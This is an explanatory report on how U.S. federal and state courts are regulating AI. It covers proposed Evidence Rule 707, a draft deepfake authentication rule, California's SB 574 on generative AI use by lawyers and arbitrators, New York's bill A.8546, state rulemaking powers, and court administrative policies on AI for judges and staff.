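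The first version of Rule 707 applied the four conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It exempted basic scientific instruments, such as a digital thermometer. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) explains that the committee chose not to amend Rule 702 because the courts had amended it only two years earlier and it covers all kinds of experts. The committee voted 8 to 1 on May 2, 2025, to seek comment on the proposed rule, with the Justice Department against. Jesse Furman, the federal trial judge in New York who chairs the committee, stressed that publication created no presumption in favour of adopting the rule.

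Even if it had passed, the rule would not have covered risk scores like the one in *Loomis*. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing or in most bail decisions, and they do not bind state courts.

### What the comments objected to

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and the committee heard witnesses on January 15 and 29, 2026.

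Commenters disagreed about whether parties offer AI output without an expert. In written testimony for the first hearing (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026), one witness called this improbable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that it is already happening, especially in criminal cases. Both sides may be describing what they see. A company in a patent dispute can afford an expert and would take a risk by going without one, while a prosecutor with a printout from a police program has less reason to hire one.

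Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Several wanted a duty to warn the other side before trial, which the committee had left to the civil and criminal rules. Some wanted an expert to explain AI output every time it was admitted, while others thought independent tests of a program's error rate could be enough.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, urged the committee to drop the rule, arguing that it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that sets conditions for using AI output without an expert also confirms that parties may do so. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

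### The redraft of May 2026

The committee met on May 7, 2026 and revised the rule's text without recommending or dropping the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the revised text in full. The four conditions remain, but the party offering the evidence must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Other proof is enough only "in exceptional circumstances". The party must also give reasonable notice.

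In the robbery case, the prosecutor would have to tell the defence about the match in advance and would usually have to present a witness who understood the program. The rule's draft note suggests questions for the judge to ask, including whether the training data represented people like the defendant and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude those results unless an expert can show through testing that the system rarely errs.

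The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", using the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This may not narrow the rule as much as the commenters hoped. A simple statistical forecast arguably meets the definition, and the redraft drops the exemption for basic instruments, keeping only an exception for facts so well established that a judge may accept them without proof.

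The committee agreed that changes on this scale would need a new round of public comment, but it decided to hear from technology experts at its October 15, 2026, meeting in Boston before asking for one. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, described this as an agreement to "dramatically delay action".

That meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. Rule 707 is still a draft. The Standing Committee, which meets on January 5, 2027, must approve both the rule and the deepfake proposal before either can go out for comment, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

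### Deepfakes

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. Deepfakes raise the question of whether evidence is authentic, and the current standard for authenticity is low. Under Rule 901, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises it is usually enough.

The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), but has not proposed it. A party who claims that an item is a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, so an unsupported claim would not delay the trial. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely genuine than not. Testimony from a witness familiar with the subject would not ordinarily be enough, because that person can also mistake a good fake for the real thing.

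At the May meeting, the committee's drafter, Daniel Capra of Fordham University, described two cases that he thought would have come out differently under the draft rule. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, over a dissent accusing it of making parties disprove fakery every time. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's word for a video despite a credible challenge. The two courts erred in opposite directions, which is a good argument for a national rule.

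The Justice Department considers existing rules adequate. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from giving notice of a deepfake challenge, since the notice would reveal their trial strategy. Another member pointed out that offering a deepfake as evidence is already a crime, and suggested waiting for real examples.

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed trial judges in January 2026, and 45% of them replied. Only 15 of the 931 respondents had faced a deepfake challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports the same figures alongside warnings from OpenAI and Meta. A narrow majority of the judges who had not faced such a challenge still wanted the rules amended.

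The survey counts challenges, so it misses any fake that fools everyone. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case the committee learned of only because one judge mentioned it in a survey answer. An informant in Texas gave the government fabricated recordings that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings, so the case is better evidence that courts miss fakes in general than that they miss deepfakes.

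### Filings drafted with AI

Neither draft concerns briefs that cite invented cases. The closest national rule is Civil Rule 11, which requires a lawyer who signs a filing to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Memorandum to the Bench, Bar, and Public* lists all the proposals published for comment with Rule 707. They would amend five civil rules and one appellate rule, but not Rule 11.

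The gap in the federal rules may be smaller than it looks, because Rule 11 already allows sanctions for citing an invented case, whether a lawyer or a chatbot invented it. The rule does not require lawyers to disclose AI use, so individual courts that want disclosure have had to require it themselves.

### The defence of a slow process

In late 2024 Furman called unreliable machine evidence "a real problem" that would get bigger, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. In 2026 his committee still had no rule to recommend. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, published that May, reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. If a rule takes effect in December 2029, more than six years will have passed since the committee began its study.

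Because the committee knows the process is slow, it plans to keep a finished deepfake rule in reserve in case it needs one. On the normal calendar, a rule published in August takes effect 28 months later, so even a finished draft would leave judges without a rule for more than two years. The law professor Rebecca Delfino objected in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that judges would wait three to five years for tools they needed.

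The first text of Rule 707 is the best argument for waiting. A faster process would have put it into force with no notice requirement and a scope that most commenters thought too broad, and correcting it would have meant going through the same stages again. Meanwhile, judges can exclude evidence in individual cases when its danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and their rulings show the committee which problems arise in practice.

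This defence works better for deepfakes than for Rule 707. A party can already contest a recording's authenticity, and reported disputes are rare. But if the civil liberties lawyers are right about criminal cases, defendants are facing untested AI output now, and whether they can challenge it depends on the judge. A rule that takes effect in 2029 will do little for someone convicted in 2027. When an earlier proposal on jurors' questions failed, the committee sent the draft safeguards to the Federal Judicial Center, which put them in its handbook for trial judges. In the meantime, the committee could send the Center its draft list of questions about AI systems for the handbook, although no judge would have to follow it.

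The slow process also gives the committee time to find expertise it lacks. Furman acknowledged in 2025 the "limits of the Committee's expertise on matters of technology" and hoped that public comment would make up for them. The comments improved the drafting but did not settle whether the rule was needed. Expert advice can be hard to rely on because some of the people who know most work for the companies that make the software. At the Boston meeting, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Brinsa notes that Anderson also works on a technical standard for labelling the origin of digital content, which would matter more to courts if detection failed. Anderson's statement was a forecast, and the panel also included academics and a government scientist, but a committee of lawyers cannot easily check such a claim.

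The committee is unelected, so its rules need consent from another source. Congress's silence is weak evidence of consent, as Frankfurter argued in 1941. Public comment is better evidence, and the committee changed the proposed rule's scope, its notice requirement and the role of experts in response to comments. Still, the public can watch the committee's meetings but not take part, and a defendant who faces a facial recognition match in 2028 is unlikely to have commented.

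Congress could act faster by writing the rule itself. It did so in 1994, when it overrode the Judicial Conference's objections and added rules admitting evidence of a defendant's earlier sexual offences. But when the committee met in May 2026, its staff reported that no pending bill would directly affect the Rules of Evidence.

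## State rulemaking power and California's 2026 statute

Congress can override any federal court rule by passing an ordinary law. Only some state legislatures have the same power over their own courts, because state constitutions divide rulemaking power differently. The same statute on AI could therefore be valid in California and void in New Jersey. In 2026 California's legislature considered making judges disclose their use of AI, dropped the idea after ten days, and enacted duties for lawyers and arbitrators instead.

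### Four constitutions

| State | Words of the constitution | Which prevails on procedure |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | The Supreme Court makes rules for court administration and, "subject to the law", for practice and procedure | The court rule |
| Florida | The legislature may repeal a court rule by "two-thirds vote of the membership of each house" | The court rule, unless the legislature repeals it |
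| California | The Judicial Council's rules "shall not be inconsistent with statute" | The statute |
| New York | The legislature keeps its power to "alter and regulate the jurisdiction and proceedings" of the courts | The statute |

New Jersey's wording, which makes court rules "subject to the law", looks about as favourable to the legislature as California's, but the state's supreme court gave it nearly the opposite meaning in *Winberry v. Salisbury* (1950). A litigant had appealed after the 45 days allowed by court rules but within the year allowed by statute. Chief Justice Arthur Vanderbilt held that the appeal was too late because "the law" meant only substantive law, so the statute's procedural deadline did not override the court's. He reasoned that any other reading would defeat the voters' aim of creating a unified court system.

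The litigant's reading of the clause was more natural, and the court was ruling on the extent of its own power. But New Jersey's voters have never amended the clause to reverse the decision, and the court has shown some restraint. In *Knight v. City of Margate* (1981) it accepted a statute restricting judges' dealings with casinos, although it could have insisted on writing such limits itself.

Florida's legislature can repeal a court rule but cannot write one. In 2013 it replaced the state courts' test for expert testimony with the federal test, on which Rule 702 is based. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the change in *DeLisle v. Crane Co.* (2018) because the admission of expert testimony is a matter of procedure. Seven months later, after three justices had retired and a new governor had replaced them, the court adopted the federal test itself.

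In California the Judicial Council, made up mostly of judges and chaired by the chief justice, writes rules for all the state's courts, and individual courts add local ones. Both kinds of rule must give way to statutes. In *Elkins v. Superior Court* (2007), a local rule required people in divorce trials to put their testimony in writing beforehand, and a judge excluded almost all of one husband's exhibits because he had not complied. The California Supreme Court rejected the rule because it conflicted with the state's evidence statutes. The legislature may not defeat or materially impair the courts' work, but that limit is generous. In *Superior Court v. County of Mendocino* (1996), the same court upheld a statute letting counties close trial courts on unpaid furlough days.

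In New York, the legislature holds the power over court procedure and may delegate part of it to the courts' chief administrator. In *Cohn v. Borchard Affiliates* (1969), the state's highest court upheld a statute that barred judges from dismissing a neglected case without first sending the plaintiff a written demand. Judges had regarded such dismissals as part of their inherent authority.

In states where statutes override court rules, a legislative majority annoyed by a ruling can rewrite court procedure within one session. If court rules override statutes instead, judges both write the rules and decide whether they are valid. New Jersey's voters, for example, can correct such rules only by amending the state constitution.

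### Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80

California's judges acted before its legislature did. In 2025 the Judicial Council adopted two texts on generative AI, one binding and one advisory.

Rule 10.430, which is binding, took effect on September 1, 2025, and gave every court that permits generative AI until December 15 to adopt a policy on its use, according to ComplexDiscovery. It covers all work by court staff, but covers judges only in tasks other than deciding cases. Each court's policy must require a label on any work given to the public that consists entirely of AI output.

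Standard 10.80 covers judges when they decide cases. California's standards are guidance, and they use "should" where the rules use "must". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, lists what the standard asks of a judge who uses generative AI:

- keep confidential information out of public AI systems;
- avoid unlawful discrimination;
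- take reasonable steps to check the output and correct errors, including in material that others prepared;
- take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content;
- consider whether to disclose the use of AI in content provided to the public.

The council therefore sets binding rules for staff work but only gives advice about judging. This protects decisional independence, because no administrative body can punish a judge for ignoring advice. It also means that a judge who briefly considers disclosure and decides against it has fully complied with the standard.

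### Senate Bill 574

On January 5, 2026, Thomas Umberg, who chaired the California Senate's judiciary committee, replaced the text of his 2025 bill on housing approvals with rules on lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. The committee's analysis of that version, *SB 574* (2026), traces its provisions to two court sources, Standard 10.80 and *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). In *Noland*, a state appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which ChatGPT had invented most of the quotations. The court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified, and the bill turned that sentence into law.

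Umberg's bill would thus require lawyers to follow much of the advice that judges had written for themselves. His committee knew of no opposition. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 on January 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB574* (2026).

Umberg extended the bill to judges on June 22, when it was in the Assembly, the legislature's other house. His amendment, included in CalMatters' collection of the bill's versions, *SB 574* (2026), would have made a judge disclose whether the judge, or anyone else who helped to research or draft a ruling, had "relied on generative artificial intelligence". The duty applied to "any order, ruling, decision, finding, recommendation, or other determination", from a one-line order moving a hearing date to a prison sentence. Because the amendment did not define reliance, a judge who read an AI-written summary at the top of a search result, then read the cases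 and wrote the ruling alone, could not have been sure whether to disclose. The amendment also did not prescribe a form of disclosure or set a penalty.

Umberg told the Assembly's judiciary committee on June 30 that he wanted transparency about how courts use AI, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026). At the time, the Los Angeles trial court was testing an AI clerk for judges. The newspaper added that the Judicial Council had adopted similar rules in 2025. That overstates the council's position, because Standard 10.80 leaves disclosure to each judge.

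The amendment lasted ten days. At the June 30 hearing, the judiciary committee agreed to replace it with a task for the Judicial Council, and the privacy committee adopted the change on July 1. The privacy committee's analysis describes the replacement as a duty to revisit Standard 10.80 every two years. But the text printed on July 2 set no interval and required the council to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary," the standard.

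### Why the judges' duty disappeared

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the change in one sentence and gave no reason for it.

The Judicial Council did not explain it either. *Status of 2026 Legislation Considered by the Legislation Committee* (Jasperson, 2026), a report to the chief justice on the bills that the council's legislation committee had considered by August 20, does not include SB 574. The council is also absent from the August 27 lists of the bill's supporters and opponents that CalMatters reproduces. It is usually willing to take positions on bills that affect its work. In the same session it opposed one that would have required courts to let the public watch certain hearings remotely, and another that would have raised the limit on small claims.

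In *AI's impact in California courts*, the lawyers Adams and Klein (2026) described a "full-blown governance dispute" over AI between the state's judges and its legislature. They published this in April, when the bill still covered only lawyers and arbitrators. Their description is evidence that the branches were already at odds, but it cannot explain a decision made in June.

The most likely explanation for the change is deference to the Judicial Council, which had issued its standard less than a year earlier. The replacement sent the question back to the council. Judges may also have objected in private. Outside pressure is an unlikely cause, because the American Arbitration Association was the only registered opponent when the committees made the change, and its published objections concerned arbitration and mediation. Constitutional doubt is also unlikely, because California's legislature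 has clear power over court procedure. The public record is not enough to judge whether legislators were right to give up this power.

### What became law

On August 31 the Assembly passed the bill 75 to 0 and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, as chapter 858 of that year's statutes, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the enacted text.

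Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. If they use it, they must keep nonpublic information out of any system that unauthorised people can reach, take reasonable steps to verify its output, and disclose its use to the court for all documents they submit. A separate provision bars any filing with a citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified, whether or not AI supplied the citation. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

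The act gives judges no new duty. Its title still mentions "judicial officers", but the only section about them is the instruction to the Judicial Council, now section 180 of the Code of Civil Procedure. That section sets no deadline for the council's review and no interval for repeating it. The council could comply by discussing Standard 10.80 at one public meeting and changing nothing. The word "publicly" does require the council to conduct its review in the open, and legislators who dislike the result can pass a statute that would override the council's view.

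Some senators may have thought the bill they were voting on included the judges' disclosure duty. The Senate staff analysis for the final vote, which CalMatters also reproduces, listed the duty among the Assembly's amendments, although the Assembly had removed it two months earlier.

From January, California lawyers must tell the judge about AI used in a filing, but judges need not tell lawyers about AI used in a ruling. There is a case for this difference, because judges must give reasons for many rulings, and the losing side can attack those reasons on appeal whoever drafted them. Judges also have no clients whose secrets could leak through a chatbot, although court files contain many other people's secrets. But Umberg's stated aim was transparency in the courts, and the enacted text does not require judges to disclose their AI use.

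The disclosure duty may also give judges little useful information. The act defines generative AI by what a system can do, and staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee warned that this definition probably covers AI features in ordinary legal research platforms. If so, careful lawyers will disclose AI use in almost every filing.

The act contains what looks like a drafting error. California law already protected represented clients from fines for their lawyers' legally baseless arguments, because a client can seldom judge whether an argument is sound. That protection referred to baseless arguments by their place in a list, paragraph (2). The act renumbered the list and put the new citation rule in paragraph (2), but did not update the reference. Four days before the final votes, ComplexDiscovery pointed out that, read literally, the protection would now cover unverified citations and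 no longer cover baseless arguments. The legislature enacted the text unchanged. A court might still follow the old meaning, but arguing the point will add to someone's legal costs.

California's bill took nearly nine months to go from its first AI text to the governor's signature, far less time than a federal rule takes. But a federal comment period might have exposed this kind of error before the text was final. California's lawmakers received the warning too late to act on it easily, because the deadline for floor amendments had passed.

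The act also overlaps with work already under way in the courts. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court, which has final say over lawyers' professional rules, asked the State Bar to consider adding the bar's AI guidance to those rules. The bar proposed amendments, which would take effect only if the court adopted them. Erin Fraser, a lawyer whose criticism ComplexDiscovery reports, asked whether regulating lawyers' use of AI belongs to the courts that admit and discipline them or to a legislature protecting consumers. In California both can regulate it, within limits. New Jersey's constitution gives the state supreme court jurisdiction over lawyers' admission and discipline, so a copy of SB 574 would face a serious challenge there even without a clause on judges.

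### New York's bill A.8546

New York's legislature has considered a bill on disclosing AI use in court filings but has not enacted it. According to Paykin's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (2026), Assembly Bill A.8546 would require anyone who files a paper drafted with the help of generative AI to attach a separate affidavit disclosing the use and certifying that a human had checked the content against its sources. The requirement would also apply to appeal briefs and take effect 90 days after enactment. The bill does not cover judges' rulings.

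Paykin, a New York litigator who chairs the state bar association's technology committee, thinks the bill is unnecessary. A lawyer who signs a filing in New York already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it is not frivolous. Professional rules forbid knowingly false statements to a court, and an old statute allows triple damages for deceiving one. In January 2026 a state appeals court used the existing rules to fine a lawyer and a litigant for filings that cited 23 invented cases. Since June 1, 2026, a statewide court rule, Part 161, has also required lawyers who use AI to make sure their filings contain no fabricated material. Part 161 does not require lawyers to disclose AI use, though individual judges may set their own requirements. A separate internal policy governs AI use by judges and court staff.

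His criticism of the drafting is persuasive. The bill's definition of generative AI covers software that approximates almost any cognitive task, so a spelling checker or a program that makes a scanned page searchable could trigger the affidavit. The bill creates no penalty of its own. A lawyer who swears falsely risks prosecution for perjury, but one who leaves out the affidavit does not.

The argument that existing rules suffice is weaker. Paykin relies on cases in which courts punished fabricated citations without any AI statute. These cases show that judges have enough power once somebody notices the problem, but they are weak evidence on whether the rules prevent it. One researcher's worldwide database of court decisions involving AI fabrications had 1,641 entries according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of July 1, 2026, and nearly 2,000 when ComplexDiscovery checked on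 August 27. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the database includes some cases in which AI use was never confirmed. Even so, the existing duties are not stopping everyone.

Requiring an affidavit would not necessarily prevent fabricated citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer cited cases that his opponents could not find. He then submitted a sworn statement with copies of the cases, which ChatGPT had also invented. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot enough not to check its citations may well swear that they were checked. California's rule against unverified citations is better because it prohibits the harmful act whatever software the lawyer used, and a court can sanction lawyers who break it.

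Paykin also warns that the statute's approach would differ from Part 161's. It would, but a lawyer could obey both, since Part 161 does not forbid disclosure. If the two did conflict, the statute would prevail under New York's constitution. A.8546 and its two Senate companions were still pending on July 2, 2026. They lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends on December 31 unless both houses pass one of them first.

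### The same duty in four states

Suppose all four legislatures enacted California's June 22 text. A trial judge then signs an order dismissing a lawsuit. A law clerk drafted the order with a chatbot and the judge checked it carefully, but the order does not mention AI. The plaintiff learns about the chatbot and appeals.

In New York the statute would almost certainly stand. The legislature already requires, under section 2219 of the state's civil practice law, that an order deciding a motion list the papers the judge used. Requiring the order to say whether anyone used a chatbot would be a small extension. New York's courts have occasionally resisted such legislation. In *Riglander v. Star Co.* (1904), an appeals court struck down a statute that made judges fix a trial date for favoured types of case. But that statute took control of the court's calendar, while a disclosure requirement would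 affect only one sentence of an order.

California's courts would probably uphold it too. The Judicial Council could not use Standard 10.80 to justify silence, because the Council's rules and standards cannot override a statute. A judge could argue that the duty materially impairs the courts' work because it covers every routine order. That is a reasonable objection to the drafting, but a weak constitutional argument after the furlough case. California's legislature already requires trial judges to explain the basis of certain decisions when a party asks.

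The plaintiff would still gain little in California. The state constitution bars appeals courts from setting aside a judgment for a procedural error unless the error caused a miscarriage of justice. If the dismissal was legally correct, the missing sentence would not have changed the result. The state's judicial discipline commission could take up a judge's repeated refusal to comply. The statute would therefore have some force, but mainly against judges who broke it openly.

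The Florida Supreme Court would probably strike the statute down. The contents of an order count as procedure because they are part of how a court conducts a case, and the legislature may not write procedural rules. Even a unanimous vote would not save the statute, because a two-thirds majority allows legislators only to repeal a rule. Supporters could argue that the statute gives litigants a substantive right to know who wrote the ruling against them. But that reasoning would make almost any procedural requirement substantive, since a lawyer could describe it as a right to have the requirement followed. Florida's legislators would do better to ask the court to adopt the duty as a rule, as it did with the expert testimony standard.

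New Jersey's legislature would face the same objection and another. The words "subject to the law" in the state constitution qualify the court's power over practice and procedure, but not its power over administration. If the justices treated disclosure as procedure, the statute would fail under *Winberry*, and if they treated it as administration, it would fail even on the reading that the litigant in that case proposed. The legislature's best argument would rest on *Knight v. City of Margate*, in which the court tolerated a statute on judges' conduct that did not interfere with the court's own authority. The justices might accept a disclosure duty on the same terms, but they would not have to.

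## Administrative authority: court policies on AI for judges and staff

A court system can regulate how its own judges and staff use AI without a statute or a rule of procedure. It can use its administrative authority, which is the power to run the courts as an organisation, including their staff, budgets, equipment, software and data. Federal administrators have so far used this authority only to advise judges on AI, while New York's have set binding requirements for every judge in the state's court system. It is unsettled how far either could control the way a judge prepares a decision.

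### Administration and rulemaking

Administrative policies apply to people who work for the courts, while rules of procedure also apply to the parties. A clerk's office that tells its staff to sort motions with an approved program is administering the court. If the court required lawyers to attach a machine-readable summary to each motion, it would be making a rule of procedure, because a lawyer who refused could lose the motion. Under federal law, the judicial council of a circuit can issue an administrative order without consulting the public, but it must give notice and invite comments before it issues a general order on practice and procedure.

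New York has used both powers. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), one advisory committee drafted both an internal policy for judges and staff and a model rule on filings by lawyers and litigants. The committee revised the internal policy after showing it to judicial leaders and senior court staff, and the policy took effect in October 2025. The state's rule on filings took effect eight months later.

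### Who can give a federal judge orders

The Judicial Conference is at the top of the federal system, but its governing statute, 28 U.S.C. § 331, mostly empowers it to make recommendations to the courts. It has more control over money and equipment. In September 2025 it approved the annual update of the judiciary's technology plan, which determines how the courts spend their technology funds (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2025). It also limits the size of judges' staffs. A bankruptcy judge in Oklahoma who took on work in another district needed its permission to hire a third assistant.

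The Administrative Office manages national contracts and networks under the Conference's direction. Its director, Robert Conrad, is a judge, but the job gives him no power over other judges' rulings.

The circuit judicial councils have the strongest formal powers. Each consists of the circuit's chief judge and equal numbers of appeals and trial judges. Under 28 U.S.C. § 332, a council makes "all necessary and appropriate orders" for the administration of justice in its circuit, and judges and employees must promptly carry them out. The council can start contempt proceedings against anyone who refuses.

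The chief judge of a trial court divides cases among the judges under the court's rules and oversees its administration, but cannot overrule a colleague. Each judge hires and supervises their own law clerks.

The bodies that govern the federal courts can disagree about technology. In May 2001 the Ninth Circuit's judicial council had staff switch off software that the Administrative Office was using to monitor internet use on court computers, because it considered the monitoring an invasion of privacy. The Judicial Conference adopted a national policy on internet use that September. The dispute is a useful precedent for AI because the judges accepted that administrators could run the network but resisted letting them monitor what chambers did on it.

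### The interim guidance of July 2025

A task force of judges, court managers, technology staff and chambers staff wrote interim guidance on AI, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent to the whole federal judiciary on July 31, 2025. The judiciary did not publish the text, but the Administrative Office summarised it in an October 21 letter to Senator Grassley, which enclosed the explanations from Neals and Wingate (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

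According to the letter, the guidance advises judges and staff not to delegate core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It recommends using "extreme caution" with AI on novel legal questions and independently verifying everything AI produces. It states that users, and those who approve the use, are accountable for the resulting work. It also advises users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom, and encourages courts to define the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

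The guidance is advisory. Conrad called its contents "suggestions" and temporary guideposts while the judiciary developed more permanent policy. Ignoring the guidance would not in itself break any rule, though a judge who did so might violate a separate duty, such as the duty to protect sealed records. The disclosure advice has the same weakness as California's Standard 10.80.

The guidance came out after Neals and Wingate had issued the rulings they later withdrew. Even if it had come out earlier, it probably would not have prevented the error in Neals's New Jersey ruling, because his stricter ban on AI in his chambers did not.

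### What had replaced it by late 2026

Nothing had replaced the Administrative Office's July 2025 interim guidance by September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, describes an update that Judge Sidney Thomas of the Ninth Circuit, who leads the task force, gave after that month's Judicial Conference meeting. The task force has 24 members and has identified more than 60 issues, from information security to probation and the work of public defenders. It has prepared 30 recommendations, including the interim guidance. Thomas expected further proposals within the next year, which the Conference would then consider.

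Federal courts are using AI for more administrative work. In the Ninth Circuit, 49% of last year's appeals came from people without lawyers, many of whom write by hand, and the court uses AI to turn their papers into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check whether tens of thousands of appeal documents meet local formatting requirements. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit explained that the software helps the clerk's office tell people when they need to correct and refile a document, but does not reject appeals. That limit is sensible, though a false alarm could still worry someone without a lawyer and waste their time.

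Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal trial court in San Antonio, who co-wrote the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, told Law360 that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). A district can approve software, block websites on its network and instruct the clerk's office. But each judge decides what chambers staff may do, so two law clerks in the same courthouse may work under opposite rules. Rodriguez also called the courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI products and training judges to use them.

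A purchasing decision may affect judges' habits more than the guidance does. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) reported in March that one of its committees was considering whether to turn on generative AI functions in the legal research products the judiciary buys. The committee had begun consulting five others, including those on budgets and judicial ethics. Turning the functions on would put generative AI in the research tools of judges who never chose it. If they stay off, judges who want them will have to look elsewhere, perhaps to public chatbots with weaker protection for court data.

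Federal administrators have been firmer about security. In 2025 and 2026 the Conference's technology committee approved policies requiring courts to follow national standards for managing equipment and for logging activity on their systems. It was more hesitant about making people register personal devices, including judges' phones, before connecting to the judiciary's network. It noted the "sensitivity of this topic" and asked for options.

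### State policies that bind judges

Several state court systems have issued binding policies instead of advice. At least four states (Arizona, California, Delaware and Illinois) adopted guidelines similar to New York's in the year before it did, according to PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025), which relayed Reuters. The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) was therefore generous in describing New York's policy as "first-of-its-kind".

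| State | Who issued the policy | Whether it binds judges | Main requirements | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (October 2025) | The chief administrative judge | Yes, for court work on any device | Approved programs only, mandatory training, review of all output | No special penalty; the judicial conduct commission can discipline judges |
| Illinois (January 2025) | The state supreme court | Yes, but it mainly permits AI use | Users must understand the tool and review its output | No special penalty; the code of judicial conduct applies |
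| Delaware (October 2024) | The state supreme court | Yes | No nonpublic information in unapproved tools, no delegation of decisions | No special penalty; the state's judicial discipline court can act |

New York's policy is the most detailed. It covers everything judges and staff do on court-owned devices and all court work on their own devices. They may use only generative AI programs that the court system's technology division has approved. The first list included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps prompts private and is not trained on them. The court system tested Copilot Chat with more than 200 judges and employees and reported mostly positive feedback.

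The confidentiality requirement may change judges' habits most. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the policy bars users from uploading confidential information to any program that does not run on a private model, and it counts filings on the docket as confidential. A New York judge therefore cannot paste a lawyer's brief into the public version of ChatGPT for a summary, even if anyone could read the brief at the courthouse.

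The policy also requires initial and continuing AI training for all judges and all other employees with computer access. This contradicts a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, who said in a June 2026 Law360 article that the Center knew of no state court system that had mandated AI training for judges. He was right about most of the country. California's Judicial Council, for example, offers no AI training, though some counties, including San Francisco and Santa Clara, require it.

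Besides judges, the committee of more than 40 that drafted New York's policy includes the state's attorney general, the Manhattan district attorney, two legislators and a Microsoft lawyer. The attorney general and district attorney run offices that regularly appear in the state's courts, and Microsoft software is on the approved list. These ties are less of a concern because court officials made the final decision and the technology division chooses the programs. Still, a court system that wants to protect its independence should publish its reasons for approving each product.

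The Illinois Supreme Court took a more permissive approach. Its policy states that AI use by judges, lawyers and litigants "should not be discouraged" if it complies with legal and ethical standards, and that judges remain responsible for their decisions. The policy does not provide the practical help judges would need. By June 2026, the trial court in Cook County, which includes Chicago, had not begun offering guidance or resources to judges who wanted to experiment with AI.

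Like New York's policy, the Delaware Supreme Court's policy limits which AI tools judges and staff may use. It also expressly forbids them to delegate decisions to AI. Pennsylvania's supreme court has a policy too. In August 2026, Widener University Delaware Law School's *Third Annual CLE Day* (2026) offered lawyers a course on the purpose and implementation of the Delaware and Pennsylvania policies.

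Courts can also use an administrative order to organise their study of AI before they restrict its use. The local courts of the District of Columbia did so in March 2024, creating a task force that includes judges (Murph 2026, *Guardrails First*). Such an order raises little difficulty about judicial independence because it assigns people to a committee without directing how judges handle cases.

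The lack of penalties in the state policies matters less for staff than for judges. A court can dismiss a clerk who uploads sealed files to a chatbot. An administrator cannot dismiss a judge, and to enforce an AI policy against one has to persuade a disciplinary body that the breach was misconduct.

### *Chandler v. Judicial Council*

The Supreme Court came closest to deciding how far federal judges can control one another in *Chandler v. Judicial Council of the Tenth Circuit* (1970). In December 1965 the council found that Stephen Chandler, the chief trial judge in western Oklahoma, was unable or unwilling to do his job efficiently, and ordered him to take no action in any case. After he protested, the council let him keep his existing cases but gave him no new ones.

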